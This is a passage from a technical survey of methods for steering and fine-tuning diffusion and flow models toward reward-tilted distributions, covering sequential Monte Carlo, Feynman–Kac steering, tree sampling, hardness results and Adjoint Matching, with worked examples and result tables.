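Best-of-$N$ sampling approximates the tilted distribution if it picks one of the $N$ samples at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, instead of keeping the best. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between the tilted distribution and the output distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. Best-of-Poisson, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), keeps the best sample but draws a random number of candidates. Its trade-off between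 reward and divergence is very close to that of the tilted distribution.

All these rules score a candidate only after it is fully generated, which wastes computation when good samples are rare. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the target and the base model, so a divergence of 10 requires roughly $e^{10}\approx 22{,}000$ samples.

### Selecting while samples are still noisy

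Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) selects samples throughout the trajectory. It runs $N$ samples, called particles, in parallel and needs an estimate $\hat V_t(x)$ of the value function. This estimate must equal the reward at $t=1$, and a common choice is the reward of the posterior mean.

1. Start $N$ particles from Gaussian noise and give each the weight $e^{\hat V_0(x)}$.
2. Resample: draw $N$ particles with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights. Promising particles get several copies and poor ones disappear.
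3. Propose: move each particle from its state $x$ at time $t$ to a random new state $x'$ at time $t'$.
4. Weight each particle by
$$w = \frac{p(x'\mid x)}{q(x'\mid x)}\;e^{\hat V_{t'}(x')-\hat V_t(x)},$$
where $p$ is the density of the base model's own step and $q$ is the density of the step actually used.
5. Repeat from step 2 until $t=1$, then resample one last time.

If the proposals come from the base model, the fraction is 1, so the weight depends only on the change in estimated value. Here is one such step with four particles.

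| Particle | Value before | Value after | Weight | Share of total | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 2.0 | 7.39 | 64% | 2.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.72 | 24% | 0.9 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 9% | 0.3 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 3% | 0.1 |

D had the highest value before the step, and it now has an 88% chance of being dropped. This corrects for earlier resampling, which favored D based on an estimated value of 2.0 that turned out to be too high.

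The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, measures how evenly the weight is spread. It is 4 when all four weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. In the table it is 2.1. Resampling discards variety, so many implementations resample only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, or only at fixed intervals.

The proposals should be random, as in an SDE, so that copies of the same sample drift apart. If the copies follow the ODE, they stay identical for the rest of the trajectory. *Feynman-Kac-Flow* (2025), which adapts SMC steering to flow models, allows either ODE or SDE steps.

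### Why the weights can correct a wrong value

Multiply the weights along one trajectory. Each estimated value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all the intermediate values cancel. What remains is

$$e^{r(x_1)}\times\prod_{\text{steps}}\frac{p(x'\mid x)}{q(x'\mid x)}.$$

The product of fractions reweights the proposal's trajectories to match the base model's distribution, and $e^{r(x_1)}$ tilts the distribution of their endpoints. With enough particles, the output follows the tilted distribution, however inaccurate the intermediate values were. The weights also account for the choice of starting noise, so SMC has no initial value function bias and does not need the memoryless schedule.

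The number of particles needed depends on the quality of the value estimates. With exact values and the ideal proposal, all weights are equal and a single particle is an exact sample. With $\hat V_t=0$ until the end, the method reduces to soft Best-of-$N$.

High dimension makes this worse. If the log-weights are normally distributed with variance $v$, the effective sample size for large $N$ is about $Ne^{-v}$, which is 37% of the particles at $v=1$ and 0.005% at $v=10$. If each of the 4,000 numbers in a compressed ImageNet picture independently added 0.01 to the variance, $v$ would be 40 and the fraction about $4\times10^{-18}$. Resampling often splits this variance into smaller pieces if the intermediate values are informative. But after many rounds, the surviving particles tend to descend from one or two early ones and share the same overall composition.

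### The Twisted Diffusion Sampler

The Twisted Diffusion Sampler (Wu, Trippe and colleagues, 2023, *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models*) improves the proposals by adding a reward gradient to each step. It computes both the gradient and the value estimates from the posterior mean, as DPS does, so with one particle it is the same as gradient guidance. With more particles, the weights correct the error in the guidance. In the earlier example with 90% of the data at $+1$, DPS sent too few samples to $-1$, and the weights would correct that proportion as the number of particles grows. The convergence theorem requires regularity conditions on the proposals and weights, but it doesn't require accurate value estimates.

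Wu and colleagues tested the sampler on 24 protein scaffold problems of the kind described earlier, using eight particles and FrameDiff, a protein model not trained for this task. The sampler had a higher success rate than RFdiffusion, a model trained for the task, on 11 problems and a lower one on another 11. Both methods failed on the remaining two. Scaffold length explained most of the difference. On scaffolds under 100 residues, the sampler did better on 9 problems and worse on 3. On longer ones, it did better on 2 and worse on 8, perhaps because FrameDiff is the weaker model for long proteins.

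Better value estimates reduce the number of particles needed. *Generative diffusion posterior sampling for informative likelihoods* (2025) constructs a new sequence of value estimates and reports a higher effective sample size than competing methods, particularly when the observation is an outlier.

### Feynman–Kac steering

Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, noticed that any weights whose product along the trajectory is $e^{\lambda r(x_1)}$ have the same limit, so the weights need not be changes in value. Their image experiments weight each particle by the exponential of the highest estimated reward it has reached so far, with a correction at the end so that the product is $e^{\lambda r(x_1)}$. This suits ImageReward, which they treat as bounded between $-2$ and 2. Weights based on changes would penalise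 a particle that reaches the maximum early, because it cannot improve further.

They resampled at only five of the 100 steps, with four particles and $\lambda=10$, and kept the particle with the highest reward. The table gives GenEval scores for three versions of Stable Diffusion. The fine-tuned versions were trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of preferred and rejected images.

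| Base model | Unsteered | Fine-tuned (DPO) | Best-of-4 | Feynman–Kac, 4 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.5 | 0.448 | 0.467 | 0.524 | 0.546 |
| SD v2.1 | 0.510 | not reported | 0.617 | 0.629 |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.581 | 0.635 | 0.649 |

Steering beat fine-tuning here, but Best-of-4 accounts for 77% to 90% of the gain over the unsteered model, and intermediate resampling adds a little more. At $\lambda=10$, a difference of 0.5 in reward makes one particle's weight about 150 times another's, so steering with four particles is closer to picking the highest-reward image than to sampling from the tilted distribution.

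Resampling matters more when the model rarely produces the desired output. In a red-teaming experiment, Singhal and colleagues steered a text diffusion model towards toxic output, which it produced 0.3% of the time without steering. Eight independent samples would include a toxic one about 2.4% of the time. Steering with eight particles and no gradients raised the toxicity rate to 64.7%.

The right $\lambda$ depends on the prompt, since the base model already produces good images for some prompts. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) sets a target for the average reward and picks the smallest $\lambda$ that reaches it. The resulting distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the base model among all distributions that meet the target.

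### Flow map trajectory tilting

Instead of the posterior mean, which is blurry at high noise, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, score the flow map's endpoint. Their value estimate is $\hat V_t(x) = t\,r(X_{t,1}(x))$, and particles follow

$$dX_t = \Big[b_t + \tfrac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\big(\nabla\log p_t + \nabla\hat V_t\big)\Big]dt + \sigma_t\,dB_t.$$

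For any choice of $\hat V_t$, the log-weight that corrects this process grows at the rate $\partial_t\hat V_t + b_t\cdot\nabla\hat V_t$. In other words, it grows as fast as the estimated value would change if the particle simply followed the ODE. A flow map's endpoint does not change along the ODE, so only the factor $t$ contributes, and the log-weight is

$$A = \int_0^1 r\big(X_{t,1}(x_t)\big)\,dt.$$

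$A$ is the average of the predicted rewards during sampling. If $\sigma_t=0$, every prediction equals the final sample and $A$ is the reward of that sample, as in ordinary importance sampling. Computing the weights requires no derivatives, but the gradient in the drift still requires a differentiable reward.

Sabour and colleagues tested the exact version on a two-dimensional ring of data that the reward tilts into a zigzag. With 10,000 particles and 500 steps, using the posterior-mean estimate led to more than 150 resamplings, and the particles collapsed into blobs. Using the flow map led to only six resamplings, and the particles recovered the zigzag.

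The text-to-image experiments use a search version, which keeps the top particles instead of resampling by weight and so does not sample the tilted distribution. The reward was a vision-language model's answer to whether the prompt is a correct caption for the image. On UniGenBench++, a benchmark of 600 prompts, the search scored 74.9 with 3,840 network evaluations. With 11,520 evaluations, Best-of-$N$ on the original FLUX.1-dev scored 73.8, and the same search with the posterior mean scored 72.9. However, Best-of-$N$ on FLUX.1-schnell, a distilled model that produces less varied but better images, scored highest.

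### Rewards defined on a whole distribution

Some goals do not apply to single samples. A user may want a varied batch, or a set of protein shapes whose average matches an experiment. Howard and Nüsken (2026), in *A Mean-Field Framework for Inference-Time Distributional Control of Diffusion Models*, replace the average reward with a function $\mathcal R(q)$ of the whole distribution. If $\mathcal R$ is concave, the best trade-off with the KL penalty satisfies

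$$q^*(x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,e^{\Psi(x,\,q^*)},$$

where $\Psi(x,q)$ is the rate at which $\mathcal R$ changes when $q$ gains a little probability at $x$. The answer appears on both sides because the reward for one sample depends on all the others. For example, take the base $N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal R = -(\text{mean}-1)^2$. Then $\Psi$ is linear in $x$ with slope $2(1-\text{mean})$, and tilting by that slope moves the mean to the same number. The only consistent mean is 2/3.

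Howard and Nüsken extend the weights of Sabour and colleagues to this case, with particles that influence one another during sampling. They prove convergence to $q^*$ as the batch grows.

### Reusing earlier trajectories in a tree

SMC throws away its intermediate results after each run. Diffusion Tree Sampling, by Jain, Sareen and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Tree Sampling*, stores them. Each node of the tree is a noisy state, its children are random next states drawn from the base model, and every node has an estimated value. One iteration has four parts:

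1. Walk down from the root, choosing each child with probability proportional to its exponentiated value.
2. At a node that may still have more children, add a new one.
3. Run the base model from there to a finished sample and compute its reward.
4. Go back up the path and reset each node's value to the log of the average exponentiated value of its children.

A node whose children have values 0 and 2 gets a value of 1.43. The rewards of finished samples thus gradually correct the decisions made at high noise, where one-step estimates are least reliable. For a bounded reward, the samples converge to the tilted distribution as the number of iterations goes to infinity.

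With a million network evaluations on class-conditional MNIST digits, the method had an FID of 0.014, compared with 0.039 for the best of four competitors. The gap was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at 0.195 compared with 0.241. (These FIDs are on a different scale from those in earlier sections.) Once the tree exists, further samples require no network evaluations, but they start to repeat if far more are drawn than the tree holds. The iterations are also partly sequential, which makes the method harder to parallelise than SMC. A greedy variant, which always follows the highest-value child, matched Best-of-$N$ on text-to-image rewards with up to five times less computation.

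### DOIT: a gradient from reward values alone

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform*, return to correcting the drift, but use only the reward's values. Their method, DOIT, estimates $\nabla V_t = \nabla h/h$, where $h(x)=\mathbb E[e^{r(X_1)}\mid X_t=x]$. The state $x$ affects the future only through the next step, whose density $p(x'\mid x)$ is Gaussian, so

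$$\nabla h(x) = \mathbb E\big[e^{r(X_1)}\,\nabla_x\log p(X_{t'}\mid x)\,\big|\,X_t=x\big].$$

The sampler simulates $M$ trajectories from $x$, checks which first steps led to high rewards, and moves in those directions. It differentiates only the Gaussian density, so it doesn't need the reward's gradient.

The guarantee concerns conditioning on an event, such as a reward above a threshold. The coin-toss construction from earlier extends it to tilting with a bounded reward. Let $\rho$ be a lower bound on the event's probability under the base model. Up to a constant, and with high probability, the total variation distance between the output and the true conditional data distribution is at most

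$$\frac1\rho\,\mathrm{TV}(p_{\text{data}},p_{\text{base}}) + \sqrt{\frac{\kappa\,L}{M^{1/6}} + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $\kappa$ depends on the noise schedule, $L$ collects logarithmic factors, and $\varepsilon$ is the error from finite steps. In the first term, an event with a probability of 1% can magnify the base model's errors a hundredfold. The second term shrinks very slowly as the number of trajectories grows, though the rate does not depend on dimension. Because of the square root, halving the error from simulation takes about $2^{12}=4096$ times as many trajectories, ignoring the logarithms.

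The practical version skips the simulations. It takes one random step, reuses the score it has already computed, and extrapolates to an endpoint, which adds no network evaluations. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it raised the average aesthetic score from 6.37 to 6.73 and took 1.7 seconds per image, while full simulation reached 6.71 and took 39.6 seconds. But each extrapolated endpoint is the same estimated mean plus a small random displacement, so this version reintroduces the bias of scoring the mean, and the theorem does not cover it. The user also has to tune its correction strength by hand.

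DOIT improves each candidate, so it combines well with selection. With four particles, Best-of-$N$ had an average ImageReward of 0.702 and Feynman–Kac steering 0.743. Best-of-$N$ with DOIT reached 0.875, almost as much as plain Best-of-$N$ with eight particles (0.896).

### When exact steering is tractable

All the convergence results above allow unlimited computation. In *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Conference on Learning Theory, 2026), Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi asked when a sampler can get close to the tilted distribution in polynomial time. They assume exact scores at every noise level and data within a bounded region. In the table, "intractable" means that no polynomial-time algorithm works for every base model, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

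| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear, $v\cdot x$ | Tractable |
| $x^\top A x$, with $A$ positive semidefinite and of fixed low rank | Tractable |
| $x^\top A x$, with $A$ positive semidefinite and of any rank | Intractable |
| $-c\,(w\cdot x)^2$, a penalty in a single direction | Intractable if the entries can be exponentially large |

The linear case has a simple formula. Completing the square in the integral for $p^*_t$ gives, in the present notation,

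$$\nabla\log p^*_t(x) = \frac{v}{\beta_t} + \nabla\log p_t\Big(x+\frac{\alpha_t^2}{\beta_t}v\Big).$$

One evaluation of the base score at a shifted point gives the exact tilted score, without drawing posterior samples. In practice, the shifted point may lie where base samples are rare and the trained network is inaccurate. Moitra and colleagues do not resolve how such errors affect the method.

Low-rank positive quadratic rewards reduce to linear ones, because $e^{\|Lx\|^2/2}$ is the average of $e^{z\cdot Lx}$ over standard Gaussian vectors $z$. The algorithm picks $z$ from a grid with the right probabilities, then samples from the distribution tilted by $e^{z\cdot Lx}$. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the rank.

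The proof for the penalty uses the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers $w$ can be split into two groups with equal sums. Let the base model choose uniformly among all vectors $x$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, where each sign puts a number in one of the two groups, and let the reward be $-(d+5)(w\cdot x)^2$ for $d$ numbers. An equal split has reward 0, and any other split has reward at most $-(d+5)$. There are only $2^d$ splits, so if an equal one exists, the tilted distribution gives equal splits more than 99% of its probability. A fast sampler for the tilted distribution would therefore solve an NP-hard problem, even though sampling from this base model is trivial.

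This reward has the same form as an inverse problem with one noisy linear measurement, so the difficulty does not come from complicated reward networks. However, the result is a worst case that uses huge numbers and an artificial base model. It does not rule out an algorithm whose running time also grows polynomially with the size of the entries, though Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely. Problems involving photographs and preference scores may be much easier. But if the standard conjecture holds, no method can steer both exactly and efficiently for every base model and reward, so a method that does both must rely on special structure in the model or the reward. This limit also applies to fine-tuning, because training time counts too.

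## Fine-tuning by regression along simulated trajectories

In fine-tuning, a student network starts as a copy of the pretrained network and is trained to match the tilted drift $b^*_t$. The values of $b^*_t$ at noisy states aren't available for ordinary regression, so the methods below compute targets from the student's own samples. The student generates a trajectory, and the reward's gradient at the final sample gives the direction that would increase the reward. A calculation along the trajectory converts this gradient into a target for the drift at each state. Training is on-policy because the states always come from the current student.

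### Two approaches that came first

A direct method based on Doob's transform is to simulate trajectories, weight each one so that together they represent the tilted process, and fit the student to the weighted trajectories. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues discuss this family of methods, which includes the cross-entropy method and stochastic optimal control matching. The loss is convex in the control (the term the student adds to the base drift), which should make training stable. But the variance of the weights grows exponentially with dimension, so these methods fail on images.

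Sequential Monte Carlo has the same problem but can spread the weighting over many resampling steps, whereas here each weight covers a whole trajectory. With $d$ independent copies of the worked Gaussian example, the log-weights have variance $d$, so the effective sample size is a fraction of about $e^{-d}$ of the number of trajectories. For a compressed ImageNet picture, which has 4,000 dimensions, this fraction is about $10^{-1737}$, and one trajectory would have practically all the weight.

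The other approach differentiates the control objective through the whole sampling run with respect to the student's weights. The discrete adjoint method backpropagates through every sampling step, which takes a lot of memory. The continuous adjoint method saves memory by solving a differential equation for the gradient backwards in time. Both work in high dimensions, but the optimisation problem is highly non-convex and training can be unstable. Adjoint Matching solves a shorter form of the backward equation and uses the solution as a regression target.

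### Adjoint Matching step by step

Let $b^\theta_t$ be the student's drift and $b_t$ the pretrained one, and let $r$ include the multiplier $\lambda$. With memoryless noise, the base SDE has drift $f_t(x) = 2b_t(x) - (\dot\beta_t/\beta_t)\,x$. One round of training has five steps.

1. Start from Gaussian noise and run the student to the end with memoryless noise, in steps of length $h$:
$$X_{t+h} = X_t + h\Big(2b^\theta_t(X_t)-\frac{\dot\beta_t}{\beta_t}X_t\Big)+\sqrt h\,\sigma_t\,\epsilon_t.$$
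2. Compute the reward's gradient at the finished sample, $a_1=\nabla r(X_1)$.
3. Carry this vector backwards along the same trajectory:
$$a_{t-h} = a_t + h\,\nabla f_t(X_t)^{\mathsf T}a_t.$$
4. At each state on the trajectory, move the student's drift towards the target $b_t(X_t)+\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}a_t$ by reducing
$$\sum_t \frac{4}{\sigma_t^2}\Big\|b^\theta_t(X_t)-b_t(X_t)-\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}a_t\Big\|^2.$$
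5. Discard the trajectories and repeat with the updated student.

The vector $a_t$, called the lean adjoint state, measures how the final reward would change if we nudged the sample at time $t$ and then ran the pretrained dynamics to the end with the same random noise. Step 3 multiplies a vector by the transposed Jacobian of the pretrained network, which takes about as much compute as one backward pass. During training, we treat the trajectory and the adjoint as fixed, so no gradient flows through steps 1 to 3 and we don't have to store the computation of the whole run.

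In the one-dimensional Gaussian example, the reward gradient is 1 at every endpoint, and the backward equation has the solution $a_t = t/s^2$, which is the value gradient found earlier. At $t=0.5$, both $a_t$ and $\sigma_t^2/2$ equal 1, so the target is the base drift plus 1. Every trajectory gives the exact answer in this example. With images, different trajectories through the same state give different adjoints, and the regression averages them.

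### What the lean adjoint leaves out

The student's drift differs from the base drift by a control $u_t = \frac{2}{\sigma_t}(b^\theta_t-b_t)$, and the control objective is the reward minus $\frac12\int\|u_t\|^2dt$. A nudge at time $t$ therefore has two further effects. It changes the control that the student applies later, and it changes the penalty for that control. The full adjoint $\hat a_t$ includes both:

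$$\frac{d\hat a_t}{dt} = -\nabla f_t^{\mathsf T}\hat a_t-\nabla u_t^{\mathsf T}\big(\sigma_t\hat a_t-u_t\big),\qquad \hat a_1=\nabla r(X_1).$$

For any fixed student, the full adjoint is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected future objective. *Reward Score Matching* (2026) uses this standard fact to place Adjoint Matching in a wider family of losses. But regression onto the full adjoint has the same gradient as the continuous adjoint method, so by itself it gives no new algorithm.

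The lean version drops the second term, which contains the Jacobian of the student's control. When the regression has converged to the optimum, $u_t(x)$ is the average of $\sigma_t\hat a_t$ over trajectories through $x$. The bracket then averages to zero at every state, so removing it leaves the average target unchanged. Removing it also eliminates some randomness and the need to differentiate the student at every step.

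The gradient-based estimator from steering gives another way to see this. It averages reward gradients over draws from the base model, weighting each draw by its exponentiated reward. The lean adjoint is the same reward gradient, carried back through the base dynamics. An optimal student already samples trajectories in the reweighted proportions, so the average of their lean adjoints equals $\nabla V_t(x)$ without further weighting.

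Until the student reaches the optimum, the regression target differs from the value gradient. In the first round, the student is still the base model, and the adjoints average to the gradient of the expected future reward, without the exponential used in the value. In the toy data of $+1$ and $-1$, with a reward of 1 at $-1$ and 0 at $+1$, that gradient is $-0.79$ at $x=0.25$ and $t=0.5$, while the value gradient is $-0.92$. (The two points must be blurred slightly for the adjoint to work.) The target changes as training sends more trajectories to the rewarded point.

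Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026), in *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, give a reason why these targets stay manageable. If the base density is at least as sharply peaked as a standard normal, in the sense of strong log-concavity, then on the straight line

$$\|a_t\|\le\frac{t}{t^2+(1-t)^2}\,\|\nabla r(X_1)\|,$$

with equality in the Gaussian case. The factor never exceeds about 1.21 and falls to zero towards pure noise. They also show that Adjoint Matching has finite gradient variance, whereas two standard score-matching losses for the same target do not.

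Image data are not log-concave, so the bound applies only where a trajectory stays near one cluster. Between clusters, the adjoint can grow. In the toy case at $t=0.5$, the derivative of $f_t$ is $+2$ at $x=0$, midway between the two clusters, and about $-2.6$ at $x=0.5$, the centre of one of them. A trajectory that stays near the middle for longer therefore gets a much larger target than one that moves toward a cluster early.

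### The 2024 results

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a flow model they had trained on licensed images at 512 × 512, using ImageReward as the reward. They ran each fine-tuning method three times on random sets of 40,000 prompts, for roughly equal wall-clock time, and evaluated it on 1,000 test prompts.

Two of the baselines maximise the reward by differentiating it. DRaFT-$K$ differentiates through the last $K$ sampling steps, and ReFL uses the reward of a one-step prediction of the finished image. Neither targets the tilted distribution, and both depend on stopping training before the images degrade. The table gives results for ODE sampling after training. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and diversity is the DreamSim score.

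| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.32 | 18.15 | 17.89 | 56.53 |
| DPO | 27.77 | 17.92 | 17.30 | 54.11 |
| ReFL | 30.06 | 19.07 | 23.06 | 32.69 |
| DRaFT-1 | 30.95 | 19.37 | 24.37 | 27.39 |
| DRaFT-40 | 30.07 | 19.45 | 24.06 | 36.53 |
| Discrete adjoint, $\lambda=12500$ | 29.28 | 18.82 | 19.73 | 53.36 |
| Continuous adjoint, $\lambda=12500$ | 29.49 | 18.98 | 21.34 | 48.41 |
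| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=1000$ | 31.41 | 19.57 | 23.29 | 43.10 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\lambda=12500$ | 31.65 | 19.76 | 24.49 | 37.24 |

At $\lambda=12500$, Adjoint Matching and DRaFT-1 have practically the same HPSv2 score, given standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3, but the DRaFT-1 images are far less varied. DRaFT-40 is similar to Adjoint Matching in both HPSv2 and diversity, and Adjoint Matching's clearest advantage over it is that its images match the prompt better. The comparison covers one base model and one training reward, and the baselines' scores would change with the amount of training.

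### What the theorem covers and what training delivers

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is the only critical point of the expected Adjoint Matching loss, meaning the only control at which no small change alters the loss to first order. If the student can represent any control, the loss therefore has no suboptimal point where training could settle. With memoryless noise, the optimal control yields the tilted distribution.

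The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent reaches the optimum. A network has a limited set of weights, so training can get stuck where no change to them helps, even though some other function would do better. The proof also assumes an exact average over continuous-time trajectories, while training uses small batches of trajectories simulated in a few dozen steps.

The discrete adjoint, the continuous adjoint and Adjoint Matching at $\lambda=12500$ all solve the same control problem, so they would have equal scores if all three had converged. Their HPSv2 scores in the results table are 19.73, 21.34 and 24.49. At least two of them were therefore still far from the optimum when training stopped, and the third may not have converged either. The advantage of Adjoint Matching here is that it optimises faster.

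Domingo-Enrich and colleagues also offset the memoryless noise schedule slightly to avoid dividing by zero at $t=0$. *Are we really tilting?* (2026) proves for Gaussian models that any schedule short of memoryless moves the mean too little and leaves too much variance, and argues that this applies to the schedules people use in practice. In the Gaussian example, though, the error from a small offset is small. Replacing $t$ by $t+\frac1{40}$ in the denominator of $\sigma_t^2=2(1-t)/t$ leaves a correlation of about 0.03 between the starting noise and the sample, and the trained mean is 0.999 instead of 1. The constant noise levels examined earlier cause much larger errors.

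### Making the backward pass unnecessary

Adjoint Matching takes a lot of compute because each round needs a long noisy simulation and then a backward pass through the network at every step. In *Efficient Adjoint Matching for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models*, Shin, Shin and colleagues (2026) attribute both requirements to the drift $f_t$ containing the pretrained network, so they replace $f_t$ with a linear drift $D_t\,x$, where $D_t$ is a known number at each time. The Jacobian is then that number, and the adjoint at any time is the gradient at the endpoint multiplied by $\exp(\int_t^1 D_s\,ds)$.

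With a linear drift, the reference process no longer produces images. It ends in a Gaussian with variance $2C-1$, where $C>\frac12$ is a constant that the user picks. The reward has to make up the difference, so its gradient becomes

$$\nabla r(x)+\nabla\log p_{\text{base}}(x)+\frac{x}{2C-1}.$$

The two extra terms turn the Gaussian back into the base distribution, and $\nabla r$ tilts that distribution toward higher reward. Shin and colleagues prove that the optimal process is identical, path by path, to Adjoint Matching's.

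Since the optimal trajectories are ordinary noised samples from $p^*$, the method doesn't simulate them either. It generates a finished image with a 10-step ODE and adds noise to reach any intermediate time. This shortcut is exact only at the optimum. The optimal control is still a fixed point of the procedure, but Shin and colleagues note that convergence is not guaranteed in general. The method also requires the base model's score at the finished sample, where the network is unreliable, so it substitutes an estimate from the noisier state, which introduces some bias.

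On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with PickScore as the reward, the adjoint phase took 0.4 seconds and 1.6 GB of memory per iteration, compared with 34.7 seconds and 73.6 GB for Adjoint Matching. Training reached a PickScore of 23.16 in 16 GPU hours, while Adjoint Matching reached 23.00 in 64. Cutting Adjoint Matching from 40 noisy steps to 10 did not help, because training then took 80 GPU hours to reach 23.03.

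In theory, every permitted value of the constant $C$ has the same optimum, but in training, PickScore was 22.53 at $C=0.501$, 23.16 at $C=0.51$ and 21.97 at $C=1$. So where these runs ended also depended on the path of optimisation.

### VGG-Flow: learning the gradient with a second network

Adjoint Matching computes the gradient afresh on each trajectory and then discards it. VGG-Flow, which Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, trains a second, smaller network to store it. The method also leaves out the noise: the student samples with the ordinary ODE during training. Its objective is to maximise

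$$r(x_1)-\frac c2\int_0^1\big\|b^\theta_t(x_t)-b_t(x_t)\big\|^2dt,$$

averaged over starting noise, where $c$ is the control cost. Let $W_t(x)$ be the best value of this objective still attainable from state $x$ at time $t$. The best change in drift is $\nabla W_t/c$, and $W_t$ obeys the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation

$$\partial_tW_t+b_t\cdot\nabla W_t+\frac1{2c}\|\nabla W_t\|^2=0,\qquad W_1=r.$$

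Liu and colleagues train a network $G_t(x)$ to approximate $\nabla W_t(x)$ directly. Differentiating the equation gives a condition that the network has to meet at every state:

$$\partial_tG_t+\nabla G_t^{\mathsf T}\Big(b_t+\frac{G_t}{c}\Big)+\nabla b_t^{\mathsf T}G_t=0.$$

The first two terms are the rate at which $G_t$ changes along a corrected trajectory, and the condition sets that rate to $-\nabla b_t^{\mathsf T}G_t$. This is a lean adjoint equation for the ODE. Adjoint Matching solves such an equation backwards from the reward gradient, and VGG-Flow penalises a network's deviation from it.

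Each training round simulates trajectories with the current student and reduces three losses:

- The consistency loss is the squared violation of the condition above.
- The boundary loss is the squared difference between $G_1$ and the reward gradient at the finished sample. Without it, $G_t=0$ would satisfy the consistency condition perfectly.
- The matching loss is the squared difference between the student's change in drift and $G_t/c$. It trains only the student.

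Learning $G_t$ from scratch would be slow, because the reward enters only at $t=1$. VGG-Flow therefore starts with a guess and trains the network to correct it. To make the guess, it predicts the finished image with one Euler step, takes the reward's gradient at that prediction and scales it by $t^2$. This resembles DPS, but it treats the predicted velocity as a constant, so it needs no backward pass through the large model. A consistency loss can use isolated transitions, so VGG-Flow keeps only five from each 20-step trajectory.

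Liu and colleagues replace several derivatives with finite differences and switch off second-order gradients, and they acknowledge that both approximations introduce bias. Their method has no result like the one for the Adjoint Matching loss, but they prove that the squared Wasserstein distance between the fine-tuned and base distributions is at most a constant times the average squared change in drift. This bound limits how far fine-tuning can move the distribution, but doesn't identify which distribution it reaches. On Stable Diffusion 3, 400 updates raised all three preference rewards they tried but reduced diversity, and a later section compares that reduction with other methods.

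### Why deterministic control has a different optimum

$W_t$ is not the value function $V_t$, even when the ODE and the memoryless SDE produce the same images. For the memoryless SDE, $V_t$ obeys

$$\partial_tV_t+f_t\cdot\nabla V_t+\frac{\sigma_t^2}2\Big(\|\nabla V_t\|^2+\Delta V_t\Big)=0.$$

The Laplacian $\Delta V_t$ comes from averaging over random futures. An ODE has only one future from each state, so the equation for $W_t$ has no Laplacian term. $W_t$ is the highest reward that correcting this future can achieve, after subtracting a penalty for the correction.

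The Gaussian example, with base $N(0,1)$ and reward $r(x)=x$, shows the effect in numbers (the calculation is made here). Under the base ODE, a displacement at time $t$ reaches the end multiplied by $1/s_t$, where $s_t^2=t^2+(1-t)^2$. The reward rises by 1 for each unit that the final sample moves, so $\nabla W_t=1/s_t$. At unit control cost, $c=1$, this is also the best change in drift. Each contribution is then multiplied by $1/s_t$ on its way to the end, and the total shift is

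$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{s_t}\cdot\frac{1}{s_t}\,dt=\int_0^1\frac{dt}{t^2+(1-t)^2}=\frac\pi2\approx1.57.$$

The tilted distribution is $N(1,1)$, while perfect deterministic control gives $N(1.57,1)$. The exact and deterministic corrections are both 1 at $t=0$. At $t=0.5$, the exact correction is 1 and the deterministic one is 1.41. At the end, the exact correction is 0 and the deterministic one is 1.

Liu and colleagues describe their objective as a relaxation and expect it to approximate the KL-regularised distribution well only when the control cost is relatively small. But in this example the overshoot is 57% at every cost $c$, because the samples move by $\pi/(2c)$ when matching the tilted distribution requires a move of $1/c$. If the goal is $N(1,1)$, setting $c=\pi/2$ would correct the overshoot, but only because this reward shifts every sample equally. With the quadratic reward from the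 discussion of few-step guidance, control that moved the mean correctly still gave the samples only a third of the correct variance.

The objectives also penalise change differently. According to *WTF?!* (2026), the zero-noise limit of the stochastic control cost is an optimal-transport regulariser, which penalises the distance that samples travel. A KL penalty depends on changes in probability, regardless of distance. In the toy data, deterministic control moves a starting point to the rewarded side if the gain exceeds the penalty for crossing, and otherwise leaves it on its original side. Tilting multiplies the odds of the rewarded point by $e$, however far apart the two points are.

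### Truncated deterministic training

In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) solve the same kind of deterministic problem with a lean adjoint, and state that this method does not yield the exact tilted distribution. They accept this to avoid the huge early noise of the memoryless schedule. They also compute the adjoint only for the last few sampling steps, where they expect the reward signal to be strongest.

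The table shows results on FLUX.2-Klein, a 4-billion-parameter text-to-image model, after training on HPSv2. Guo and colleagues report HPSv2 as a fraction, so 0.290 corresponds to 29.0 in the earlier table. Coverage measures how much of the base model's distribution the fine-tuned model still reaches.

| Method | HPSv2 | ImageReward | Coverage | Seconds per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.290 | 1.074 | – | – |
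| DRaFT-1 | 0.458 | 1.556 | 0.080 | 24.7 |
| ReFL | 0.466 | 1.473 | 0.047 | 24.1 |
| Deterministic adjoint, last step | 0.413 | 1.470 | 0.376 | 32.2 |
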